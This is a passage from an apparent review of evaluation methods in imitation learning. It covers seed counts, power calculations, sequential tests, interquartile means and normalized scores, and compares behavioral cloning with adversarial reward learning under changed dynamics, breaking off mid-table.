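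The benchmark also includes AIRL and DAgger. Comparing every pair of the four methods on every task takes 30 tests and lowers the threshold to 0.0017. Patterson and colleagues suggest making fewer comparisons, chosen to fit the research question, since each added comparison requires more runs.

### What the interval leaves out

In the same table, DAgger scored 442 ± 9 on Hopper, where the expert scored 2631. The interval is one of the narrowest on that task, but the score is very poor. The five seeds agreed closely because they shared the same settings, which may have been wrong for the task. An interval over seeds describes what would happen if someone repeated the experiment with the same settings. It doesn't show how the method would perform with other learning rates, network sizes or amounts of data.

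Gleave and colleagues suggested that DAgger might not perform well on Hopper, since its inventors had not tested it there. They made a similar point about AIRL on Walker. AIRL also scored poorly on Ant (−110 ± 37), although its inventors had reported good results on a modified version of that task. In the library's later benchmark, with ten seeds, DAgger's normalized score on Hopper was 1.01 and AIRL's on Ant was 0.98. Both are far better than a reader would have expected from the original intervals.

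The ranking of GAIL and cloning also changed. On HalfCheetah, cloning led by 436 in the first benchmark and trailed by 79 in the second. On Hopper, it trailed by 428 in the first and led by 17 in the second. Welch's test gives a p-value below 0.01 for all four differences. The benchmarks used different versions of the environments, which put the returns on different scales, and the settings may have changed too, so the published scores aren't enough to identify the cause of the reversals. The reversals still show that a difference can depend on the experimental set-up even when it is highly significant over seeds.

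### Two groups from one algorithm

Too few seeds can also make identical methods look different. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the original GAIL, ten times on HalfCheetah with the same settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted the average of each. The two curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave a p-value of 0.0016.

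One split can't show how often these false differences occur. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of those splits would differ at the 5% level by chance alone. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) first reproduced the problem by comparing DDPG, another reinforcement learning algorithm, with itself. With five seeds in each group, Welch's t-test gave a p-value of 0.031. To measure how often this happens, they then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test found a difference that did not exist.

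With five seeds per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap gave one about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate, because a few scores don't represent the full range of possible scores well. Colas and colleagues therefore advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

### Calculating the number of runs

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If both methods have standard deviation σ and their true means differ by δ, the number of runs needed for each method at the 5% level is

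n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per method, and halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The last column of this table uses a standard deviation of 0.05 on the normalized scale, close to GAIL's on Ant in the later benchmark.

| Runs of each method | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | Detectable difference in normalized score |
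|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The formula underestimates the detectable difference in the first few rows because it treats σ as known. With five runs, the detectable difference is closer to two standard deviations. Correcting for five tasks raises the constant in the formula from 15.7 to about 23.4, so detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 24 runs.

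No single number of seeds suits every method, because the spread varies so much. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, five runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah had a mean of 3,523 and a standard deviation of 1,341. At that spread, detecting a 10% difference would take about 230 runs per method. Cloning's standard deviation on HalfCheetah in Gleave and colleagues' benchmark was about 3% of its mean, and the formula gives only two runs for the same relative difference. (Nobody could estimate the spread reliably from two runs, of course.)

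Colas and colleagues compared that version of DDPG with a variant that averaged 4,905. With five seeds, the difference of 1,382 was not significant under Welch's test, and they calculated that the test would miss a real difference of that size 51% of the time, or 19% of the time with ten seeds. They then ran ten seeds and found a difference of 1,633, with a p-value of 0.0037. Their calculation was for a one-sided test, whereas the two-sided formula above gives 12 runs.

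The calculation requires an estimate of σ from a pilot study, and a small pilot tends to underestimate it. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the true standard deviation is 1 but five pilot runs give an estimate of 0.6, so the researcher plans 7 runs when 17 are needed. Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, a stricter significance threshold than 5%, and more runs than the formula prescribes. Most imitation papers use fewer than 20 runs even in their main experiment.

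### Rare failures

The formula also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Patterson and colleagues describe a case where they don't, in which they trained DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm for discrete actions, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of the runs failed badly and the rest did well, so a sample of ten runs had about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no failures. In their example, all ten runs did well, so the average was too high and the spread too small. Four of the confidence intervals they tried did not contain the true mean.

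Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case and 30 for an accurate estimate of the mean. A set of 20 runs still contains no failures about 36% of the time, and a set of 30 about 21% of the time. An interval based on Bernstein's inequality, which makes very few assumptions, did contain the true mean with ten runs. But it was so wide that detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

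Patterson and colleagues generally prefer the bootstrap because it doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, while Colas and colleagues default to Welch's test because the bootstrap is unreliable in small samples. The choice matters little with 30 runs. With five, neither method can reveal a failure that didn't occur in any of the runs. Plotting every run's score at least shows readers when a run failed, which a mean and an error bar can hide.

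### Stopping early

A researcher who doesn't know the size of the difference in advance may want to add runs until the result is clear. Doing this with an ordinary test is a form of p-hacking, because each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Sequential tests control the false positive rate across repeated looks.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test that can stop early, for comparing policies on physical robots. Researchers typically run 10 to 60 such trials per policy and record each as a success or failure. They first choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials. STEP spreads that 5% evenly over the trials. After each trial, it stops if the two policies' success counts differ by enough to keep the false-positive risk within the amount allowed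 so far.

In a towel-folding experiment, the two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and STEP could have stopped after 19 trials of each. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, STEP reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues calculated that about 500 trials would be necessary if those were the true success rates. The sample-size formula gives about 490 (15.7 × 0.2/0.08²), since the variance is about 0.2 at success rates in that range.

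STEP compares two trained policies rather than two training methods. The towel-folding policies were in fact two checkpoints from the same training run. To compare cloning with GAIL, a researcher would have to count each training run as one trial, and returns are not simple successes or failures. A newer test might be suitable. N-SCORE, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, accepts any score with fixed limits, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets on the new method, starting with a stake of 1:

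Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ · (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)).

Here r_new and r_old are the two scores in trial n, and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stake to bet, which the procedure sets before using that trial's scores. If the new method is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the researcher can stop as soon as it does. With ξ at 1, the stake reaches 20 after nine trials if the new method scores 0.4 higher in every trial, and after 32 if it scores 0.1 higher.

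N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. These trials were evaluations of already trained policies, so N-SCORE is untested for comparing training runs. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several policies, which involves many pairwise comparisons (15 for six policies), and limits the chance of making any false claim.

### The cost of more runs

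The main objection to this advice is that training runs are expensive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning for language models. It finds that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 99 seeds per method when the standard deviation is five points, and says that almost nobody runs that many. For large models or physical robots, even ten runs may be impractical.

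The objection is weaker for the tasks in this literature. At the training times in Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's 2021 comparison, 30 runs on one task take nine minutes for cloning and 22 hours for GAIL, so there is little reason to report only five runs of cloning. But if both methods have the same spread and GAIL has five runs, going from 5 to 100 runs of cloning cuts the standard error of the difference by only a little over a quarter, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the GAIL runs.

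Pairing runs can also reduce the number needed. Patterson and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same starting states in each pair of runs and analyzing the differences within pairs, which removes the variation that the two methods share. Using the same seed number for both programs may not give them the same starting states. If one program draws more random numbers while building its networks, the environments will start differently, so the environment needs its own seed. When demonstrations are scarce, pairing runs by demonstration set would probably help too.

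How much seed noise matters depends on the size of the gap between methods. In Ho and Ermon's comparison with four trajectories, GAIL led by about 1.05 on HalfCheetah, which seed noise of the size in the imitation benchmarks could not plausibly explain. The gap between well-trained methods can be too small to measure in practice. In the library's later benchmark, GAIL scored 2,399 on Walker and cloning scored 2,393, a difference of a quarter of a percent that would take about 2,100 runs of each method to confirm.

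## How should scores from several tasks be combined?

Averaging raw returns across tasks is a poor way to judge which method did better overall, because each task has its own reward scale. In the 2023 benchmark by Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, which gave every method the same search budget, GAIL's returns with 25 demonstrations average 6,368 over the four robots and cloning's average 4,619. HalfCheetah alone accounts for 83% of that difference, partly because good policies get more than twice as much reward there as on any of the other robots.

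Percentages of the expert's return put tasks on a similar scale but are misleading when returns are negative. On Reacher, Spencer and colleagues' cloned policy returned −4.9 and the expert −4.4, so the cloned policy scored 111% of the expert's return although it did worse. The normalized score also puts tasks on a similar scale, and it works with negative returns because it measures how far a policy has moved from a random policy's return toward the expert's.

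### Who sets the scale

The average normalized score still depends on the choice of expert and random policy. Over M tasks, the difference between the averages of methods A and B is

(1/M) Σ (A's return − B's return) / (expert's return − random return).

Dividing by the gap between the expert's score and the random policy's score gives a task more weight when its reference expert is weaker. Suppose method A leads method B by 500 points on one task and trails by 600 on another, and the expert beats random by 5,000 on both. B is then ahead by 0.01 on average. With the same raw scores but a weaker expert on the first task, only 4,000 above random, A would be slightly ahead.

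Many papers use the reference scores that Fu, Nachum and colleagues published with their collection of recordings, *D4RL* (2020). *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them as −280 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah, −20 and 3,234 for Hopper, and 2 and 4,592 for Walker. Other papers set their own. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) used an expert that scored 5,082 on Walker. Two papers on ordinary reinforcement learning, *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), put the top of the Walker scale at 3,946 and 6,704. The table converts cloning's returns with 25 demonstrations to each of these scales.

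| Source of the reference scores | Top of the scale on Walker | Cloning on HalfCheetah | Cloning on Hopper | Cloning on Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL | 4,592 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* | 5,082 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* | 3,946 | 0.54 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 6,704 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

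The same Walker policies score from 0.74 to 1.26. The last two papers use a newer version of the robots' environments, so their scales were not meant for these returns, but even the first two rows differ on whether cloning beat the expert on Hopper and Walker. A paper that reports normalized scores therefore needs to print its reference scores too. Some papers mix conventions. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) uses the average return of the expert recordings as the top of the scale for the running robots, but uses D4RL's fixed references for two robot-hand tasks.

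### Scores above 1

*Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation* (2025) describes scores above 100 (1 on the scale used here) as surpassing the expert. This is reasonable in offline reinforcement learning, where the aim is to earn reward. But in imitation learning, a perfect copy would earn only the demonstrator's average return.

The reference expert, whose return sets a score of 1, may also differ from the demonstrator. According to the figures in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, D4RL's expert recordings average 0.88 on HalfCheetah, 1.09 on Hopper and 1.07 on Walker on D4RL's own scale. A perfect imitator would therefore appear to fall short of the expert on HalfCheetah and to beat it on the other two. Cloning's 1.01 on Hopper is slightly above the reference expert's score but below the demonstrator's, while its 1.08 on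 Walker is about equal to the demonstrator's. For imitation, it is better to set 1 at the average return of the demonstrations, since a score of 1 then means that the learner matched the return of the policy it copied.

### The interquartile mean

Once the scores share a scale, researchers must still choose how to summarize them. They usually used the mean or median of the task averages until *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) argued against relying on either.

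One extreme task can dominate a mean. In one set of results on 55 Atari games, scaled so that 1 is human level, two algorithms scored above 50 on a single game. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the average over all 55, almost as much as reaching human level on every game. The median can hide poor results, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing it. It is also noisy and biased when there are few runs. For one algorithm, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of that algorithm's lead over another.

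Their alternative is the interquartile mean (IQM), calculated as follows:

- Normalize the score of every training run on every task.
- Pool all the scores. Four tasks with ten runs each give 40.
- Drop the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, here ten scores each.
- Average the remaining 20.

Pooling is essential because the trimming then applies to individual runs, so a task can lose its failed runs and keep its good ones. To compare the summaries, Agarwal and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, drew smaller samples from those runs, and checked how much each summary varied. In one test, they compared an algorithm with an artificially improved copy of itself. It took about 25 runs per game to establish a 25% improvement with the median and 100 to establish a 10% one, but far fewer with the IQM.

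This advantage may not hold for simulated robots. Trimming makes an average more precise when the scores include extreme values, but less precise when they follow a bell curve, as Agarwal and colleagues note. On the running robots, few normalized scores are far above 1, so the highest quarter seldom contains scores that would distort a mean. Robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations can be an exception, since Orsini and colleagues' best agent scored 5.55 on one of them.

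### Intervals from resampling

An IQM from a few runs needs an interval around it, and Student's t-distribution doesn't directly supply one for a trimmed and pooled score. Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment:

- For each task, draw as many runs as the researcher made, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
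- Pool the drawn runs from all tasks and compute the IQM.
- Repeat this thousands of times.
- Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means that each task supplies the same number of runs to every resample. Without stratification, some resamples would contain more runs from easy tasks and others more from hard ones, which would add variation that repeating the same benchmark would not produce.

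They then checked whether the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. They ran one algorithm 200 times on each of the 26 games and treated the resulting score as the true value. They drew 10,000 smaller sets from those runs, computed an interval from each, and counted how many contained the true value. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. With about ten or more, they worked well for both the IQM and the median. Bootstrapping each game separately required 20 to 30 runs, and on many games even 30 were too few.

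Three runs are too few for a reliable resampling interval, even for an ordinary mean. Resampling n runs gives a variance for their mean that is, on average, (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With three runs, the interval is about 18% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value roughly 89% of the time. With ten runs, it is about 5% too narrow. Pooling tasks doesn't remove this error, because resampling underestimates the variance on every task.

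The recommendation of ten runs per task comes from an Atari benchmark with 26 tasks, which gives 260 scores. The standard robot benchmarks have four or five tasks, so ten runs per task give only 40 or 50 scores. Ten runs may still be enough there, but the Atari check doesn't show that they are.

The interval also treats the tasks as fixed, so it estimates how the summary would change with new training runs on the same robots, not with new robots. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the tasks, the intervals became much wider. With only four robots the effect would be very large, because a random draw of four tasks with replacement leaves out HalfCheetah 32% of the time.

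### Profiles and the probability of improvement

A performance profile shows information that a single number loses. For every score τ, it plots the share of all runs, across all tasks, that scored above τ. If a quarter of a method's runs fail, the curve drops to 0.75 near the left edge. If one method's curve is never below another's, the first method is at least as good at every threshold. The curves often cross, in which case the ranking depends on which part of the score range matters to the user. The point where a curve passes 0.5 is the median of the pooled runs, and if no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean.

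The probability of improvement measures how often method A beats method B. On each task, the researcher compares every run of A with every run of B, gives A one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and divides by the number of pairs. The results are then averaged over tasks. Suppose three GAIL runs on one task score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20, and three cloning runs score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40. GAIL wins five of the nine pairs, a probability of 0.56, although cloning has the higher mean (0.70 against 0.67). The measure ignores the size of each win, so a method that is always 1% better gets the same perfect score as one that is always twice as good.

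Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published work and found that many claimed advances looked doubtful. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, several newer methods had only a 50–70% chance of beating the method they were said to improve on, and one had a 40–50% chance. On six simulated control tasks, which are closer to those in the imitation literature, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to beat.

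No method of combining scores can correct for differences in how researchers collected them. One Atari paper reported each run's best result from ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the paper's baseline by the same rule, it scored far higher than the new method. Imitation learning researchers create the same problem when they report the best checkpoint for one method and the last for another.

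### Cloning and GAIL with 25 demonstrations

The returns from the 2023 benchmark show how much the choice of summary can matter. The D4RL paper has no reference returns for Ant, so the Ant scores below use those from *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, which are −326 for random actions and 5,229 for the expert. The scores for the other three robots use D4RL's reference returns.

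| Task | Cloning's return | GAIL's return | Cloning, normalized | GAIL, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,698 | 5,558 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,551 | 11,392 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | 3,272 | 3,468 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Walker | 4,956 | 5,056 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

The mean of cloning's four scores is (0.90 + 0.47 + 1.01 + 1.08)/4 = 0.87. An approximate IQM drops the lowest and highest scores and averages the other two, which gives (0.90 + 1.01)/2 = 0.96. The next table adds two measures from Agarwal and colleagues. One is the mean of the lowest quarter of scores. The other is the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, counting any score above 1 as 1.

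| Summary | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Approximate IQM | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.01 |

GAIL scores higher than cloning on every measure, but cloning looks close to expert level by the IQM and clearly short of it by the mean. The two differ because the approximate IQM drops HalfCheetah from cloning's score entirely, and that task accounts for two thirds of GAIL's lead in the mean and 85% of cloning's optimality gap. If cloning had scored zero on HalfCheetah, its mean would have fallen to 0.75, but its approximate IQM would still have been 0.96.

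The choice of Ant expert matters too. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* puts the top of the Ant scale at 3,942, though for the newer environment. On that scale, Ant becomes each method's highest score, so the approximate IQM drops it as well. The IQM is then 1.05 for cloning and 1.09 for GAIL, which most readers would consider level. The means are 0.94 and 1.13, slightly further apart than before.

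The IQM can also lower cloning's score. With ten demonstrations, cloning did well only on Walker, and the approximate IQM drops that result, giving 0.40 compared with a mean of 0.47. With five demonstrations, the choice of summary hardly matters, since cloning's mean and approximate IQM are both below 0.2 and GAIL's are both above 1.

A real IQM would pool the 40 individual runs, which the published table doesn't contain. Most of the ten lowest cloning runs, which the IQM would discard, were probably on HalfCheetah, but the confidence interval there is so wide (± 1,780) that a few HalfCheetah runs may have scored high enough to be kept. The table's returns are already trimmed, because Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank took the IQM over 30 test episodes and then again over ten seeds. A policy that fell in six of its 30 episodes could have almost the same reported return as one that never fell.

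Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank judge behavioral cloning favorably when data is plentiful, which is fair for three of the four robots. Their plot of the interquartile mean (IQM) over all four would mislead someone with a task like HalfCheetah, but they also publish the results for each robot.

### Failures that the IQM drops

The imitation library's results page, which covers ten runs on each of five robots, shows the effect with a properly pooled IQM. This time a reward-learning method benefits.

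| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GAIL | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

AIRL trails cloning by 0.14 on the mean but by only 0.02 on the IQM. It did badly on Walker and very unevenly on HalfCheetah, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.41. Many of its worst runs fall in the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards. Computing AIRL's IQM from its five task averages instead of its 50 runs would give 0.84, so an IQM approximated from task averages, like the one for the 2023 benchmark, can be quite inaccurate.

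Patterson and colleagues object to this property. They saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In a simulated moon landing, some agents flew off and collected huge penalties until the episode timed out. In a task with a cliff, a few agents learned to jump off it immediately every time. They argue that dropping such runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings rather than giving a clearer picture of it. They also warn against choosing the IQM merely because it requires fewer runs.

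The objection is serious for anyone who will run the policy on a robot. If ten of 40 runs score 0 and the other 30 score 1, the IQM is a perfect 1, even though one training run in four produces a useless or dangerous policy. The mean of 0.75 reflects the failures, but a method that always scores 0.75 would have the same mean.

The argument for the IQM applies to large benchmarks with few runs per task. Some Atari games are trivial and others nearly impossible, and scores on these can obscure the differences researchers care about. With three to ten runs per task, one extreme run may also change the mean substantially. Patterson and colleagues accept that the IQM makes sense across such collections of environments, and they report that its designers intended it for that use. They object mainly to using it on the runs of a single task.

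Comparisons of cloning with reward learning fall between these cases. They combine only four or five tasks, and none of the standard robot tasks is known to be impossible. A low score usually means that a method failed on a task where others succeeded, which readers want to know. The mean of the lowest quarter of scores, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest for tracking progress on the hardest tasks, would show those failures directly. For the running robots, it seems worth reporting alongside the IQM and the score on each task.

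### Recent practice

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practices but are too few to estimate how common each one is. All four normalize their scores. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), which proposes an imitation method that learns offline and then continues learning in the environment, uses D4RL's formula for its overall evaluation. Hoang and colleagues' standard deviations for ContraDICE describe the spread of runs but not the uncertainty of an overall score. But ContraDICE's lead over cloning was so large that the choice of summary is unlikely to matter for that comparison.

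The choice between mean and median matters more for Chirra and colleagues' automatically discovered reward, which had a higher mean score than AIRL's formula on the MuJoCo robots but not a higher median. Omi and colleagues use the interquartile mean (IQM) to summarize scores across environments.

Using the recommended software doesn't guarantee a correct interval. The imitation library's page reports summaries computed with rliable, which Agarwal and colleagues released, yet GAIL's IQM of 0.957 lies outside its reported interval of 0.965 to 0.970. AIRL's mean of 0.792 is exactly the upper end of its interval, 0.709 to 0.792. Judging by the standard deviations on the same page, that interval should extend to about 0.87. The error makes AIRL's result look about twice as certain as it was, but it doesn't change the comparison of means, since cloning's 0.93 is still higher.

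## Are the claims about changed dynamics better tested?

The claims about changed dynamics are not yet better tested. Fu and colleagues' original tests of reward transfer did not include behavioral cloning. Later studies that do include it usually train the reward learner in the new environment but leave the clone unchanged, and they give few details about how they tuned the clone. Still, the argument for reward learning is stronger here than on the standard benchmarks, because tuning a clone in the old environment cannot teach it what its actions do in a new one.

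### A moved wall and a damaged robot

An example in Fu and colleagues' appendix shows how a reward can work in one environment and fail in another. In state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and from either one the agent returns to S. It earns +1 when it returns from A and −1 when it returns from B, so the expert always chooses a. A learner could instead infer a reward of +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b, which makes the same policy optimal. If the environment then changes so that a leads to B, an agent trained on the inferred reward still chooses a and receives a true reward of −1 on every return. Fu and colleagues proved that a reward can keep the right policy under every possible change of dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

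They tested this on two tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze around a wall that is open on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, the four-legged robot Ant learns to run with its normal body and is tested with its two front legs shrunken and disabled. For each task, they learned a reward in the original environment, then used it to train a new policy in the changed one.

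On the damaged Ant, training on AIRL's state-only reward produced an average return of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward. GAIL's old policy, which got no further training, scored −59. GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that judges whole trajectories, scored about −44 with either a state-only or a state-action reward. In the maze, state-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. All scores are means of five runs, reported without error bars.

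GAIL's unchanged policy is a reasonable substitute for the missing behavioral clone, since it ran well on the normal Ant and had never controlled the damaged one. A bigger problem is that the AIRL agent trained with the damaged body and GAIL's policy did not. The 189-point gap between them therefore combines the effects of the reward and the extra training. GAN-GCL's failure does show that training on a poor reward isn't enough.

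Fu and colleagues describe the behavior from their transferred rewards as optimal or near-optimal, but on Ant it earned 41% of the return obtained with the true reward. They chose hyperparameters by grid search but did not report the ranges or whether they scored candidates in the old or new environment.

### Two more groups test AIRL

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) used the same two kinds of change. Its method, EAIRL, adds a term for empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. The term is meant to keep the policy from copying the demonstrations too narrowly, so that the reward is learned from a wider range of behavior.

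On the damaged Ant, EAIRL scored 348 ± 43, state-only AIRL 176 ± 27 and the true reward 433 ± 14. The ± values are standard deviations over five trials. AIRL again earned 41% of the true reward's return, so another group reproduced the earlier result. In the maze the methods were closer, at −7.0 for EAIRL and −8.1 for AIRL.

EAIRL's reward depends on the action as well as the state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers every possible change of dynamics and Qureshi and colleagues tested only two. They point out that the true reward for walking robots includes a penalty for large joint forces, which a state-only reward can't express. Their AIRL agents moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

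They did not include a behavioral clone or an unchanged policy from any other method. They ran AIRL with the hyperparameters its inventors suggested, but gave their own method separate settings for reward learning and imitation. For example, the weight on the empowerment term was 1 for reward learning and 0.001 for imitation. Suggested settings are a sensible default, but they favor the new method if only that method was tuned to these tasks.

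A third group obtained much worse results for AIRL. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* is mainly about measuring how far apart two rewards are, but it includes a rerun of the maze test:

| Reward used for training in the new maze | Qureshi and colleagues | *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | −6.59 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.07 | −22.7 |
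| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 | −29.0 |

The second group ran AIRL with a software library's default settings, apart from longer training, but tuned two other reward-learning methods. Those two learned from labels or comparisons based on the true reward and transferred well. The researchers acknowledge that they weren't trying to rank the algorithms. The reinforcement learning algorithms also differed (TRPO in the first column, PPO in the second), so we can't tell from the table why AIRL did so much worse.

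### Rewards that can't train a second policy

The rerun also tested the rewards in the original maze. The policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 from the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished AIRL reward averaged −27.3. The reward therefore failed even before the wall was moved, so the poor score in the new maze is weak evidence about the effect of changed dynamics.

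Fu and colleagues had noticed this problem. As training continues, the discriminator can forget what it learned about earlier, weaker policies. A new policy also performs poorly at first, so it gets little useful guidance from that discriminator. To reduce the forgetting, they also trained the discriminator on experience from the previous 20 iterations.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found the same failure on larger tasks. On Ant, new policies trained on a standard adversarial reward earned a negative return in the original environment, and on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid they plateaued well below expert performance. The paper's improved version, IRL++, keeps experience from all earlier policies, averages the rewards of five discriminators, and occasionally restarts the learner's policy from random weights. On Ant, these changes together raised the correlation between the learned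 and the true reward from 0.14 to 0.67, and the restarts alone raised it to 0.63.

A learned reward can be worse even when the original policy scores well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories, rather than from demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer improved its return but lowered the return of new policies trained on the finished reward. They suggest that the comparisons came to contain mostly good behavior, so the reward was trained on little bad behavior.

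Transfer studies also need to retrain a policy on the learned reward in the original environment. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the reward failed to transfer or never worked on its own.

### Transfer studies that include cloning

Sapora and colleagues compared cloning with their reward learners on changed versions of Hopper, Walker and Ant, using 100 expert trajectories and five seeds. In one test, the environment replaced the policy's action with a random one 5% of the time. In the other, they made ten variants of each robot with random limb sizes and joint ranges. Both IRL++ and the full method, EvIL, beat cloning on every robot in both tests, and cloning dropped further when the body changed.

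EvIL also learns a shaping term that speeds up training on the reward. It finds this term through an evolutionary search with 300 generations of 64 candidates, each of which requires a shortened training run. The search therefore takes about 19,200 runs in the old environment, before any retraining in the new one. The paper recommends the method only where a simulator that takes little compute is available. The clone did not interact with either environment, and the paper's hyperparameter tables list settings for reward learning and shaping but none for cloning.

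The test with random actions may mainly measure how well a policy recovers from unfamiliar states, rather than how well a learned reward transfers. The robot's body stays the same, so most of the expert's actions should still be good. In the comparison on two robot arms, policies that copied blocks of actions coped with added noise without a learned reward or any practice.

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, introduced Labyrinth, a benchmark of small grid mazes with separate layouts for training and testing. They designed it because the usual benchmarks require little generalization. On Hopper, for example, a program that looked up the nearest recorded state and repeated the expert's action earned 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert.

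They gave each method a picture of the maze and trained it on 100 layouts of five by five tiles. These are the success rates on the training layouts and on 100 new ones:

| Method | Training layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 1,000 passes through the data | 37% | 2% |
| GAIL | 61% | 3% |
| IUPE, which imitates from states alone | 75% | 5% |
| Cloning, 10,000 passes | 100% | 34% |
| Cloning with a larger network (ResNet-18) | 100% | 53% |

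In the main comparison, every method failed on the new layouts, and the differences between their success rates (2%, 3% and 5%) are within chance. But cloning had not learned the training layouts either. Ten times as much training raised its success on new layouts from 2% to 34%, and a larger network raised it to 53%. Cloning's original scores therefore reflected undertraining as well as a limit of the method. Gavenski and Rodrigues ran these extra tests only for cloning, to check whether the benchmark was too hard, so the results don't show that cloning is better than GAIL.

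Labyrinth doesn't test reward transfer, since no method could train in the new layouts and GAIL's discriminator wasn't used there. It also differs from the damaged Ant because the picture shows the new walls, so a policy that has learned to read the picture can find its way without new data.

### A 2026 comparison with several environments

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide the best-controlled comparison with cloning. They used small artificial problems with 20 states and five actions, where the best policy for any reward can be calculated. For each of 20 runs, they generated ten environments with the same true reward but different dynamics. They gave each method 100 expert trajectories and tested it on 1,000 unseen environments.

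The scores below measure how far the learner falls short of the best policy in its worst environment, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "even" sets, the training environments differ from one another by similar amounts. In the "uneven" sets, some are close to each other and others far apart.

| Method | Source of demonstrations | New policy for each test environment? | Even sets | Uneven sets |
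|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | One environment | No | 15.05 | 20.01 |
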